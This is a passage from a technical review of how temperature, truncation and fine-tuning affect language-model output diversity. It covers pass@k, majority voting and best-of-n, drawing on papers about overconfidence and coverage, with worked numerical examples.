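| Top-k | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Min-p | 0.29 ± 0.13 | 0.80 ± 0.16 |
| Top-p | 0.25 ± 0.12 | 0.86 ± 0.13 |
| Temperature only | 0.25 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.12 |

An oracle that chose just two tokens well produced more varied text than any combination of temperature and cutoff, although the spreads overlap and its lead over top-k in variety of wording is tiny. Adding top-p gave no more variety than temperature alone. The oracle is impractical because it has to complete and evaluate a text for every candidate token.

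### Why small losses compound

A cutoff that discards a few valid continuations at each step discards most valid answers over a whole sequence. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for every rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens, even if the cutoff changes at each step. They call a step hard if every high-precision cutoff there discards at least a fixed share of the valid continuations. Precision and recall for a whole answer are each the product of their values at every step. A rule with high overall precision can therefore use loose cutoffs at only a few hard steps, and its recall shrinks exponentially with the number of remaining hard steps.

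Suppose an answer has 20 hard steps, and at each one any cutoff with at least 95% precision discards at least 20% of the valid continuations. To keep overall precision at 90%, the cutoffs can fall below 95% precision at no more than two steps, because three such steps would bring overall precision below 0.95³, or about 86%. The cutoffs at the other 18 steps each discard at least 20% of the valid continuations, which leaves at most 0.8^18, or about 1.8%, of the valid answers.

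The proof assumes that the hard steps exist, and the evidence for them comes from the measurement with the model judge. Both the measurement and the theorem treat all kept tokens as equally likely. In ordinary sampling at T = 1, a token at rank 35,007 is so unlikely that keeping it does little harm. The trade-off matters once the temperature is high enough to draw such tokens fairly often, and drawing them is the only way to reach the stories they begin.

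Losing 98% of the valid answers can also be harmless. There are so many possible stories, for example, that 2% of them is still more than anyone could sample. For a mathematics problem, the loss matters if the cutoff removes the only workable approach.

### Uneven probability among the valid tokens

Even if a model ranks every valid token above every invalid one, it can spread probability very unevenly among the valid ones. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model, to name a random city in the world, nearly all its answers came from a small set of cities, and most were "Valparaíso, Chile".

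To measure this without a judge, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used tasks whose valid answers they could list. One asked for two, three or four random digits, so every sequence of that length was valid and should have been equally likely. A harder version added a condition on the sum of the digits. Another task asked for a random US state. For each task, they read the model's logits along every valid answer and calculated validity and diversity exactly at each temperature.

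With Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a few three-digit sequences were orders of magnitude more likely than the rest. Raising the temperature moved some probability to the rare sequences but even more to invalid text. This trade-off between diversity and validity became steeper as the sequences grew from two digits to four, and adding a condition on the sum made it steeper still.

A further test used a cutoff based on how many tokens were valid at each step, but not on which ones. If five tokens were valid, it kept the top five. In the US-state task with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cutoff reached the ideal result, with validity and diversity both at 1.0. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, so once the rest were removed, a high temperature could even out their probabilities without letting in invalid tokens. Top-k, top-p and min-p fell short because no fixed setting matched the number of valid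 tokens at every step. For unconstrained digits, the same cutoff often came close to the ideal across four model families. It did not when the digits had to meet the condition on their sum, because the models ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

The US-state result shows that the argument against temperature doesn't apply to every task. A high temperature works well if the model ranks the valid options above the invalid ones and the software can identify the cutoff between them. Tasks with a short list of options, such as legal moves or names from a fixed set, may meet both conditions. A free-form proof rarely would, because whether a token is valid depends on everything the model could write after it.

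The exact results come from answers a few tokens long, and there is little evidence for longer reasoning. In a case study of one programming task, Banayeeanzade and colleagues ranked complete solutions by probability. Correct and incorrect solutions were mixed throughout the ranking, and a few correct solutions held most of the probability assigned to correct ones. This pattern would make temperature a poor tool for search, but a single task is not enough to establish how common it is.

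### The price of evening out the probabilities

A second theorem by Banayeeanzade and colleagues shows why temperature alone cannot fix an uneven distribution, even with a perfect ranking. It assumes that all valid answers have the same length and that the number of valid next tokens, v, depends only on the position in the answer. It also assumes that the valid tokens hold the top v ranks and that each token has q times the probability of the one ranked above it, where q is less than 1.

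The invalid tokens then have a total probability of about q^v. Keeping this total low requires a small q, but a small q also makes the valid tokens' probabilities unequal. Raising the temperature raises q, which makes the valid tokens more equally likely but also makes invalid tokens more likely.

Suppose each token at a step is q times as likely as the one ranked above it, only the top two are valid, and the invalid tokens may have a total probability of at most 1%. That total is q², so q is at most 0.1 and the top token is at least ten times as likely as the other valid one. The effective number of valid choices is then at most 1.36 instead of 2. Ten such steps give 1,024 valid answers, but their effective number is at most about 21.

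As the permitted share of invalid tokens approaches zero, so does q, and the effective number of choices at every step approaches 1. In that limit, sampling effectively covers only about 1/1024 of the valid set after ten branching steps with two valid tokens each, and a smaller share if any step has more than two.

The theorem uses one number, q, to set both the differences among valid tokens and the size of the invalid tail. It would not apply to a distribution that was flat over the valid tokens and then dropped steeply. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call the geometric form a convenient proxy. When they fitted curves to real logits, the top-ranked tokens followed it, but the probabilities further down fell much more slowly, which leaves more invalid probability for a high temperature to amplify. The theorem also covers only temperature sampling without truncation. Under its assumptions,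 a cutoff after rank v would eliminate the problem.

### Why lowering the temperature works better than raising it

Lowering the temperature usually improves quality, but raising it is a much less reliable way to increase coverage. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains this asymmetry by comparing a model with a reference distribution, such as human writing. Here precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under the reference. Recall is the share of the reference that the model covers, so random text adds nothing to recall despite its high entropy.

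They first prove an upper limit on precision:

precision ≤ s × exp(ZL / T)

where s is the share of all possible token sequences that are acceptable, L is the length of the sequence and Z is the largest gap between any two logits at the same step. A similar limit holds for recall. At extremely high temperatures all sequences become equally likely, and precision can be no higher than s, which is tiny for any text of useful length. At ordinary temperatures the limit is usually empty. If one token in a thousand is acceptable at each step and Z is 30, the right-hand side drops below 1 only at temperatures above about 4.3.

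Their simplified example is closer to ordinary use. At every step, the reference gives equal probability to K acceptable tokens out of V. The model matches the reference except at two positions. At one, it favours some acceptable tokens over others, and a higher temperature corrects this imbalance. At the other, it gives a small probability to unacceptable tokens, and a higher temperature increases that probability.

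With V = 100 and K = 10, suppose the model gives 47.5% to the neglected half of the acceptable tokens at the first position and 5% to unacceptable tokens at the second. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the neglected half's share to only 48.7%, while the share of acceptable sequences falls from 95% to 59%. When a model is already close to the reference, a higher temperature adds little coverage and can lower precision a lot. Verine and colleagues prove that in such cases, and also whenever acceptable tokens are a tiny part of the vocabulary, recall falls once the temperature passes some point.

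In experiments, a small model trained to multiply two-digit numbers modulo 97 behaved as predicted. As temperature increased, its recall first rose and then fell to zero. On story writing and on CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, recall improved little or not at all before it fell.

For programming, Verine and colleagues used pass@1 as precision and pass@100 minus pass@1 as recall. This difference is an awkward measure of coverage because it rises if pass@1 falls while pass@100 stays the same.

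### Training for coverage first

Verine and colleagues conclude that a model should learn broad coverage in training, so that users can lower the temperature when they need precision. Standard training maximizes the log-probability of each token in the training text, weighting every token equally. One of their alternatives multiplies each term by the model's current probability for that token, raised to the power 1 − α. With α = 1.4, training concentrates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, so a token with probability 0.01 has a weight of about 6.3, while one with probability 0.9 has a weight of about 1.04.

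On story writing with the 1-billion-parameter Olmo-1B, standard training gave a precision of 81.4% and a recall of 8.9%. One alternative loss raised recall to 11.9% but cut precision to 54.2%. Another raised recall to 12.6% and left precision almost unchanged.

The programming results are less encouraging for search. On MathQA-Python, a set of simple programming problems, the α = 1.4 loss raised Olmo-1B's recall from 36.6% to 46.1% but lowered pass@1 from 42.0% to 30.1%. The sum of the two is pass@100, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 samples, which fell slightly from 78.6% to 76.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, pass@100 rose from 47.8% to 51.6%. Verine and colleagues also report that training with their losses can be less stable than standard training.

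### The right amount of randomness in the wrong places

In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) looked for the temperature at which a model is exactly as varied as its training text. They used OLMo because its training data is public. They took short openings from that data, usually three tokens long, and compared the original continuations with the model's. They measured variety with a version of the Vendi score that subtracts the variety already present in the openings.

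With 20,000 openings, the real continuations scored 339. OLMo's scored 297 when sampled at T = 1 without truncation, 287 with top-p at 0.9, and 219 with greedy decoding. The order was the same for Pythia and GPT-Neo, two other open model families. All three models had about a billion parameters and were base models, so some narrowing was present before post-training.

A temperature of about 1.9 raised OLMo's entropy to that of the training data, but partly by producing implausible text. Wu and Farnia estimated that 7% of the continuations fell outside the range of the real ones. The continuations were also less predictable under a separate language model, with an average negative log-probability of 4.94, compared with 4.68 for the real text. By default they were only two tokens long, which left little room for errors to build up.

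Wu and Farnia propose generating ten continuations for each opening, then shifting weight from the common ones to the rarer ones while staying as close as possible to the original samples. In a separate test with 1,000 answers to a prompt about a vibrant North American city, this moved weight from Toronto and Vancouver to Miami and Denver and raised the effective number of answers from 13 to 17. On OLMo, only about 2% of the reweighted continuations fell outside the range of the real ones. However, their average negative log-probability was 3.71, which is further from the real text's 4.68 than the high-temperature result is. The reweighted text was too predictable to match the training distribution either. Reweighting also cannot add a continuation that the model didn't generate.

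Some models already produce too much variety, so a general rule to raise the temperature would make them worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compared four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters with people. On survey questions, two answers from the same model typically agreed 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers for three of the models, and about as often for the fourth. On programming problems, the models' solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times as similar to one another as human solutions, where a ratio below 1 means more variety than people's.

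Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought all four models close to the human level of diversity on the surveys. In programming, it moved them towards that level, raising diversity in some and lowering it in others. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model whose distribution is close enough to the target must have nearly the same diversity. The converse is false because two distributions can have the same entropy while favouring different texts, as the OLMo experiment illustrates.

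### Alternatives that are rare but still within reach

A higher temperature might fail to restore diversity because the model cannot produce the alternatives. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, tested this on six models with between 1.7 billion and about 120 billion parameters, using puzzles whose complete solution sets they knew. In each puzzle, the model had to match five items to five values under a list of exclusions, and there were two, four or six valid solutions.

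Every model gave one solution much more often than chance would explain. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models that Hou and Tang studied most closely gave their least frequent solution in only 4 to 10% of requests. When extra facts ruled out all the other solutions, they gave the remaining one in at least 95% of requests, however rare it had been before. This shows that the models could find the rare solutions, but it does not prove that they considered them when answering freely, because the extra facts make a puzzle easier.

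A higher temperature did little to bring out other valid solutions. In the same three models, adding 0.25 to the usual temperature raised the effective number of solutions, as a share of all valid ones, by only 2 to 7 percentage points. A larger increase made two of the three produce almost no valid answers. Hou and Tang found that the favoured solution was often the one that a systematic search would reach first, for example by starting with the item that had the fewest possible values. This may explain why temperature had so little effect, because random changes to individual tokens can reword each step of such a search without changing the order in which the model tries the options.

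## How overconfidence limits best-of-n

With a perfect verifier, the accuracy of best-of-n is pass@k with k equal to n. Standard training instead optimizes pass@1, the probability that a single sample is correct. These two objectives agree on any single problem but can conflict across many problems. A model that gains accuracy by becoming more confident can lose much of the accuracy that repeated sampling would have added.

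### Why higher accuracy can mean lower coverage

If a model solves a single problem with probability p per sample, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p at every k. So a model that is more likely to solve the problem in one sample is also more likely to solve it in a hundred.

A benchmark score averages over problems, so the better of two models at k = 1 can be the worse one at k = 100. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025; a different Chen from the one who led the Codex study) shows this with two problems. One model is certain of its answers to both, but only its first answer is right. The other gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1.

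| Samples per problem | 1 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hedging model | 10% | 47% | 52% | 88% | 99.5% |

The certain model gains nothing from more samples because each one repeats the last. The hedging model overtakes it at the seventh sample and approaches 100% as more are drawn. A model that was certain and right on both problems would beat either model, so hedging helps only where the model might be wrong.

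The reversal comes from diminishing returns. At k = 100, raising p from 0 to 0.01 adds 63 percentage points to pass@k, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds almost nothing. So for a given average p, pass@k is highest when every problem has the same p and falls as successes concentrate on fewer problems.

Real models' success rates vary widely from problem to problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed existing answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 128 school competition problems from the MATH dataset. On average, 27% of samples were correct. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128.

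### How confident a model should be

Chen and colleagues also work out how much probability a model should put on its most probable answer to get the highest pass@k. They rank the model's answers to each problem by confidence and assume that a higher-ranked answer is correct at least as often as a lower-ranked one. This assumption is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, because it concerns only the order of the answers, so confidence can be far above accuracy. They checked it on a Llama model fine-tuned on MATH, and accuracy fell roughly steadily over the 16 most probable answers.

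The case of two candidate answers is simple enough to solve exactly. Let a be the share of problems on which the favourite is right, and suppose the other candidate is right on the rest. If the model gives the favourite probability q, then k samples miss the right answer with probability

a(1 − q)^k + (1 − a)q^k.

For k of 2 or more, this is smallest when

q / (1 − q) = (a / (1 − a))^(1/(k − 1)).

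With a = 0.8, the best q is 1 for a single sample, 0.80 for two, 0.59 for five and 0.54 for ten. So a calibrated model, with confidence 0.8 in answers that are right 80% of the time, is more confident than is ideal for three or more samples. This lowers pass@k only slightly, and nearly all the loss comes from extreme confidence. At k = 10, pass@k is 99.9% at the best q, 97.9% at q = 0.8 and 82% at q = 0.99.

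Chen and colleagues prove an upper and a lower bound on the best maximum confidence when there are more candidates. Both bounds are 1 for a single sample and fall as the number of samples grows. In the case they plot, the top-ranked answer is right on half the problems and the second-ranked answer on a quarter. The best maximum confidence is then between 0.60 and 0.67 for two samples, between 0.37 and 0.52 for ten, and between 0.33 and 0.50 for 256.

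These bounds depend on how often the answer at each rank is correct, averaged over problems. If a model could identify a group of problems on which its top-ranked answer was always correct, it could put all its probability on that answer for those problems without hurting best-of-n performance. The bounds therefore count against confidence only where the top-ranked answer is often wrong.

### Fine-tuning Llama-3 on mathematics

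Chen and colleagues first noticed the conflict when they fine-tuned the base model Llama-3-8B with the standard cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the training answer. They trained the model on 12,000 MATH problems for four epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on 500 others. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@k for k of about 4,000 |
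|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Single-sample accuracy (pass@1) rose in every epoch, while pass@256 fell by more than 20 points overall. Choosing the checkpoint by pass@1 would mean using the fourth epoch, which is the worst of the four when drawing 16 or more samples.

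The columns also show that success became more uneven across problems. If every test problem had the same p, raising pass@1 from 4.4% to 7.4% would raise pass@16 from 51% to 71%. The measured pass@16 instead fell from 30.0% to 22.9%. The extra correct samples must have come mostly on problems that the model could already solve within a few tries.

To see whether confidence was responsible, Chen and colleagues measured the probability of the model's greedy answer on each test problem. This probability rose steadily over the four epochs, and by the end only a small fraction of the highly confident answers were correct. The model had therefore started to repeat one wrong answer on the problems it got wrong, instead of trying others.

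Using a larger model from the Llama-3 family did not avoid the problem. The 70-billion-parameter version's pass@1 rose from 5.9% to 7.9%, with a peak of 8.2% in the third epoch, but its pass@256 fell from 68.8% to 44.2%.

Because the model answered directly, however, it is doubtful how many of its correct samples were solutions rather than lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With about 4,000 samples, it solved 80.5% after the first epoch and 35.8% after the fourth. The same number of random guesses would solve about 98%. The drop shows that the model's guesses became less varied, but it is little evidence that the model lost an ability to solve the problems. Less varied guessing probably also explains some of the lost coverage on MATH, where many answers are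 small integers.

### The part played by easy examples

Chen and colleagues used MATH's difficulty ratings to investigate which training examples caused the harm. For each difficulty level, they took batches of problems that the model had not yet seen and calculated how a small training step on each batch would change a test loss based on pass@256.

Early in the first epoch, training on problems of every difficulty level reduced this loss. Near the end of the epoch, training on the two easiest levels no longer reduced it, and training on the easiest level increased it. By then the model was more confident on easy problems than on hard ones. A likely explanation is that further training on an easy problem adds almost nothing to its pass@256 but sharpens the model's distribution in general, including on problems where its most likely answer is wrong. The calculation shows the harm but does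 not establish that this explanation is correct.

### A loss that limits confidence

If overconfidence causes the loss of coverage, a training method that limits confidence should restore it, at some cost to pass@1. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard loss for each example with

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where p is the probability the model gives the training answer and N is the number of samples the user plans to draw. This is the negative logarithm of pass@N. Its gradient is the standard gradient multiplied by

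F = N p (1 − p)^(N − 1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

For N = 1 the factor is always 1, which gives back standard training. For N = 256 it shrinks quickly as p grows:

| Probability of the training answer | pass@256 on that example | Factor F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23% | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 0.00003 |

An answer with probability 0.05 is almost certain to appear among 256 samples, so making it more likely barely reduces the loss. Standard training would keep pushing that probability towards 1.

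An example with a tiny factor takes up space in a training batch but contributes almost nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced any example whose factor was below 0.3, which for N = 256 means any answer with a probability above about 0.8%. This partly explains how their method limits confidence, because the model stops training on an answer while its probability is above that threshold.

The results matched the prediction. After four epochs with N = 256, Llama-3-8B was much less confident in its greedy answers than after standard training, and its confidence fell as the N used in training increased. For each number of samples k, the highest pass@k came from a model trained with N close to k. The standard model did poorly when k was large, as did models trained with large N when k was small.

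Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, repeated the experiment with another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, after two initial epochs of standard training. These are their results for direct answers on MATH:

| Training loss | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |
| N = 4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 67.6% |

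The standard errors are about 2 points, so the gain of 7.8 points at 64 samples is fairly certain and the loss of 2.3 points at one sample is less certain. The model trained with N = 16 reached 59.8% with 32 samples, the same as the standard model with 64. It is clearly the better choice for someone who has a verifier and can draw dozens of samples, but not for someone who shows users a single answer.

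The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of confidence, because the factor F also shifts training effort from easy problems to hard ones. Better learning of hard problems could explain part of the gain, but it would not by itself explain why pass@1 falls or why the best N follows the number of samples so closely.

### A milder effect with written-out reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so the direct-answer experiments probably exaggerate the problem. Chen and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on full solutions. To apply their loss, they estimated the probability of the right final answer by sampling 64 solutions per training problem. They estimate that this sampling takes about ten times as much computation as the training step.

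| Epoch | Loss | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | N = 64 | 5.0% | 34.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | Standard | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| 3 | N = 64 | 8.3% | 42.6% | 63.1% |
| 5 | Standard | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| 5 | N = 64 | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With standard training, pass@64 rose by about 10 points and then levelled off. The 0.8-point drop between the third and fifth epochs is about the size of its standard error. Confidence in the most common final answer also rose only slightly, which fits the idea that confidence drives the loss of coverage. The modified loss still helped pass@64, raising it 3.4 points by the fifth epoch, but it lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points.

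So for models that reason in writing, this evidence points more to a missed improvement in coverage than to a collapse. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and covers only supervised fine-tuning, while most reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also adapted the loss to the individual steps of formal proofs, where it gave small gains.

### What near-identical samples do to majority voting

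Everything so far assumes a perfect verifier. Majority voting works without a verifier, but it succeeds only when the right answer is the most common one, a much stricter condition than appearing once. For the Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers that Iyengar analysed, pass@k on MATH eventually reached 98%, while voting stayed near 43% however many samples it used.

Whether a vote picks the right answer depends on how many samples are wrong and how many of those agree with each other. If three of eight samples are right and the five wrong ones all differ, the right answer wins by three votes to one. If four of the wrong samples agree, the right answer loses by four to three. If all eight samples give the same answer, voting returns what a single sample would have given and uses eight times the compute.

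Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers agree. The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so it could compare the two modes within the same model. Each model answered every problem in five mathematics and science benchmarks eight times in each mode.

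In all ten pairings of model and benchmark, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On 500 MATH problems, for example, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The pattern also held on problems where both modes made at least two errors, in all nine pairings that had enough of them. This check was needed because reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from different problems.

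This should make voting less useful on the problems that reasoning models still get wrong, and there is weak evidence that it does. Althoubi looked at problems where fewer than half of the samples were right. Across eight models, counting each Qwen3 mode separately, voting gave the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), partly because the reasoning models had so few such problems.

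When smaller models answer harder questions, voting can be less likely to give the right answer than a single sample. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from each of two models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

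Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be selected, whether or not it is right. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.3, one wrong answer has 0.5, and the other wrong answers share the remaining 0.2. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote over 64 samples is right only about 3% of the time.

Bahuguna's percentages make voting look worse than it was overall, since they count even a tiny loss on a question the model almost never got right. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a minority of questions outweighed the losses on the rest.

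Agreement was a poor sign of correctness in that study. On the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, compared with 25% for random guessing. Weighting the votes by confidence does not seem to help either. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods across eight models and five benchmarks. The weights almost never changed which answer won, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote.

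The right answer can win a vote without having a high probability, as long as it is more probable than every other answer. Ousherovitch and Tewari point out that a right answer with probability 0.35 easily wins a large vote if the next most probable answer has 0.10. Training that pushes 0.35 towards 1 would barely change the result of that vote. They designed a loss that concentrates on problems where the right answer is close to winning, and used it to train Mistral-7B on written-out solutions. The best version raised accuracy with 64 votes from 23.9% to 26.2%. The standard errors are about 2 points, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

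### Best-of-n with an imperfect scorer

Most scorers make mistakes, which changes the case for hedging. Iyengar gives an exact formula for a simple version of best-of-n, in which the verifier accepts or rejects each sample and the system returns an accepted one at random. If the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the chance of returning a right answer from n samples is

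(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n), where s = tp + f(1 − p).

The second part approaches 1 as n grows. The first part is the share of accepted answers that are right, and drawing more samples cannot raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already shown that false acceptances impose this kind of limit. They found that when a wrong answer is penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

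In the two-problem example, the hedging model never overtakes the certain one if the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The certain model stays at 50%, since it always solves the first problem and never the second. The formula gives the hedging model, with p = 0.1 on both problems, a ceiling of 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), which is also 50%, even though its pass@k approaches 100%. If the verifier accepts only 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling rises to 91% and the hedging model takes the lead at the eighth sample. Low confidence is therefore much more useful with a proof checker or thorough tests than with a scorer that often accepts wrong answers.

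Near-identical wrong answers can help an imperfect verifier. For example, suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a random tenth of all distinct wrong ones. If 10 of 100 samples are right and the 90 wrong ones all differ, it accepts about nine wrong answers, and the returned answer is right about 53% of the time. If the 90 wrong samples are exact copies, the verifier usually rejects them all, and the returned answer is right 91% of the time on average. Varied errors give a scorer more chances to make a mistake, much as Yano and colleagues found for reward models with very large samples.

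That benefit disappears if the scorer also rates highly the wrong answer that the model keeps repeating. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of MATH problems were marked correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. Adding more judges mostly repeats the mistake. When none of the samples is right, as is usual when a model is confidently wrong, even a perfect scorer can't help.

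Samples can also be too similar for a scorer to rank, even when one is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74.

Ties like this were common in Landesberg's main test, where GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. Choosing the top-scoring answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

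Much of this loss came from the scoring method. On a separate set of answer pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, which inflates both shares. The candidates also came from several models and prompts, so repeated samples from one confident model would probably be harder to tell apart and leave less room for improvement.

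*Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both voting and best-of-n fail. A model trained with repeated rounds of preference tuning wrote three solutions to a geometry problem. All three followed nearly the same steps to the wrong answer, 1/4, so neither method could select a correct one. Li and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that pushes the model away from the answers its previous version favoured. The resulting model tried coordinates, a division into regions and an argument from bisectors, and both methods could then find the right answer, 1/2.

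Their benchmark results are less clear-cut than this example, because greater variety did not always bring a greater benefit from voting. They compared standard and modified training on four pairings of model and dataset, with a vote over ten samples. With preference tuning, the modified models gained more from voting than the standard ones in three of the four pairings. With reinforcement learning, the modified models gained less in all four, although their final accuracy was higher because their single answers had improved so much.

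Whether best-of-n or voting worked better also depended on the difficulty of the problems. Li and colleagues tested their models with two reward models. On grade-school problems, best-of-n beat voting with both reward models. On MATH, it beat voting only with the stronger one. On the hardest problem set, voting beat best-of-n with either reward model, presumably because the reward models were no longer reliable there.

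### When a confident model needs no search

One could object that a good enough model doesn't need varied samples, because if its first answer is right, generating alternatives wastes computation.

The objection is correct for problems where the confident answer is right, and better models have more such problems. In Althoubi's Qwen3 models, the share of problems with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 37% to 14% when reasoning was switched on, averaged over the ten pairings. Voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the problems where a model was mostly right. For a user whose questions are nearly all ones the model gets confidently right, training for coverage would not be worth the loss in pass@1.

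The objection fails on the remaining problems, which are the reason people use search. It is hard to tell beforehand which group a problem belongs to. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had reasoning switched on, final answers whose tokens had higher probability were more likely to be wrong, after accounting for other signals. With reasoning off, they were less likely to be wrong.

Agreement between samples is more useful, at least for saving computation. In Althoubi's data, it separated right answers from wrong ones well on MATH. Bahuguna tried a rule that draws eight samples, stops if at least six agree, and otherwise votes with 64. The rule used about two thirds as many samples as always voting with 64, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points. It saved computation on easy questions but corrected none of the confident errors, because it also stops early when the samples agree on a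 wrong answer.

As models improve, confident errors may also make up a larger share of the errors that remain. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while the number of unanimous errors stayed level or rose slightly. However, they sampled at a temperature of only 0.5, which makes unanimity more likely, and a second attempt is less likely to help on factual questions than on mathematics.

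When all of a model's samples give the same wrong answer, drawing more samples is of little use, but another model may not make the same error. Llama-3.1-70B unanimously gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got unanimously wrong, though it was not necessarily right on the rest. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so two models may make different mistakes and still fail on largely the same problems.

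## Which stages of training narrow the outputs

Much of the confidence that limits best-of-n comes from post-training. Yang, Li and Holtzman found branching factors two to five times higher in base models than in their post-trained versions, but that comparison does not separate the effects of each post-training stage. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR can all concentrate probability on fewer outputs, in different ways. How much each stage narrows the outputs depends on its data and on how much variety remains after the earlier stages.

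### How each stage concentrates probability

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example answers, so a model that learns perfectly is exactly as varied as its examples. Suppose a base model uses four approaches to a type of problem with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an effective number of approaches of 3.6. The examples come from a teacher model that uses one approach 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly over the other three. Perfect imitation then lowers the effective number to 1.5. Repeated passes over the same examples can lower it further, as in the Llama-3-8B model that lost coverage with almost every epoch.

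Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method of preference tuning, compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage. DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers just by making the rejected one less probable, and the probability that answer loses may go to answers that were already common.

In theory, DPO's ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score according to the preferences, and β sets how close the model must stay to its frozen copy. With β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.2 shifts two equally likely answers to 88% and 12%, so a mild preference can make the model strongly favor one answer.

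In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own samples, so an approach that never appears among them can never earn a reward. A common correct approach also gains faster than a rare one. In the simplest case, with one adjustable logit per approach, the average update to each logit is proportional to

p × (reward − average reward)

where p is the approach's current probability. Suppose approach A has probability 0.40 and approach B 0.04, both always give the right answer, and all other samples are wrong. A's logit then rises ten times as fast as B's. The reward treats the two approaches equally, but A's lead grows because the model samples it more often.

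### When identical samples earn identical rewards

A common RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), draws a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of such a group is

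p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

This is 92% at p = 0.01, 50% at about p = 0.083 and less than 1% at p = 0.5. It rises again as p approaches 1.

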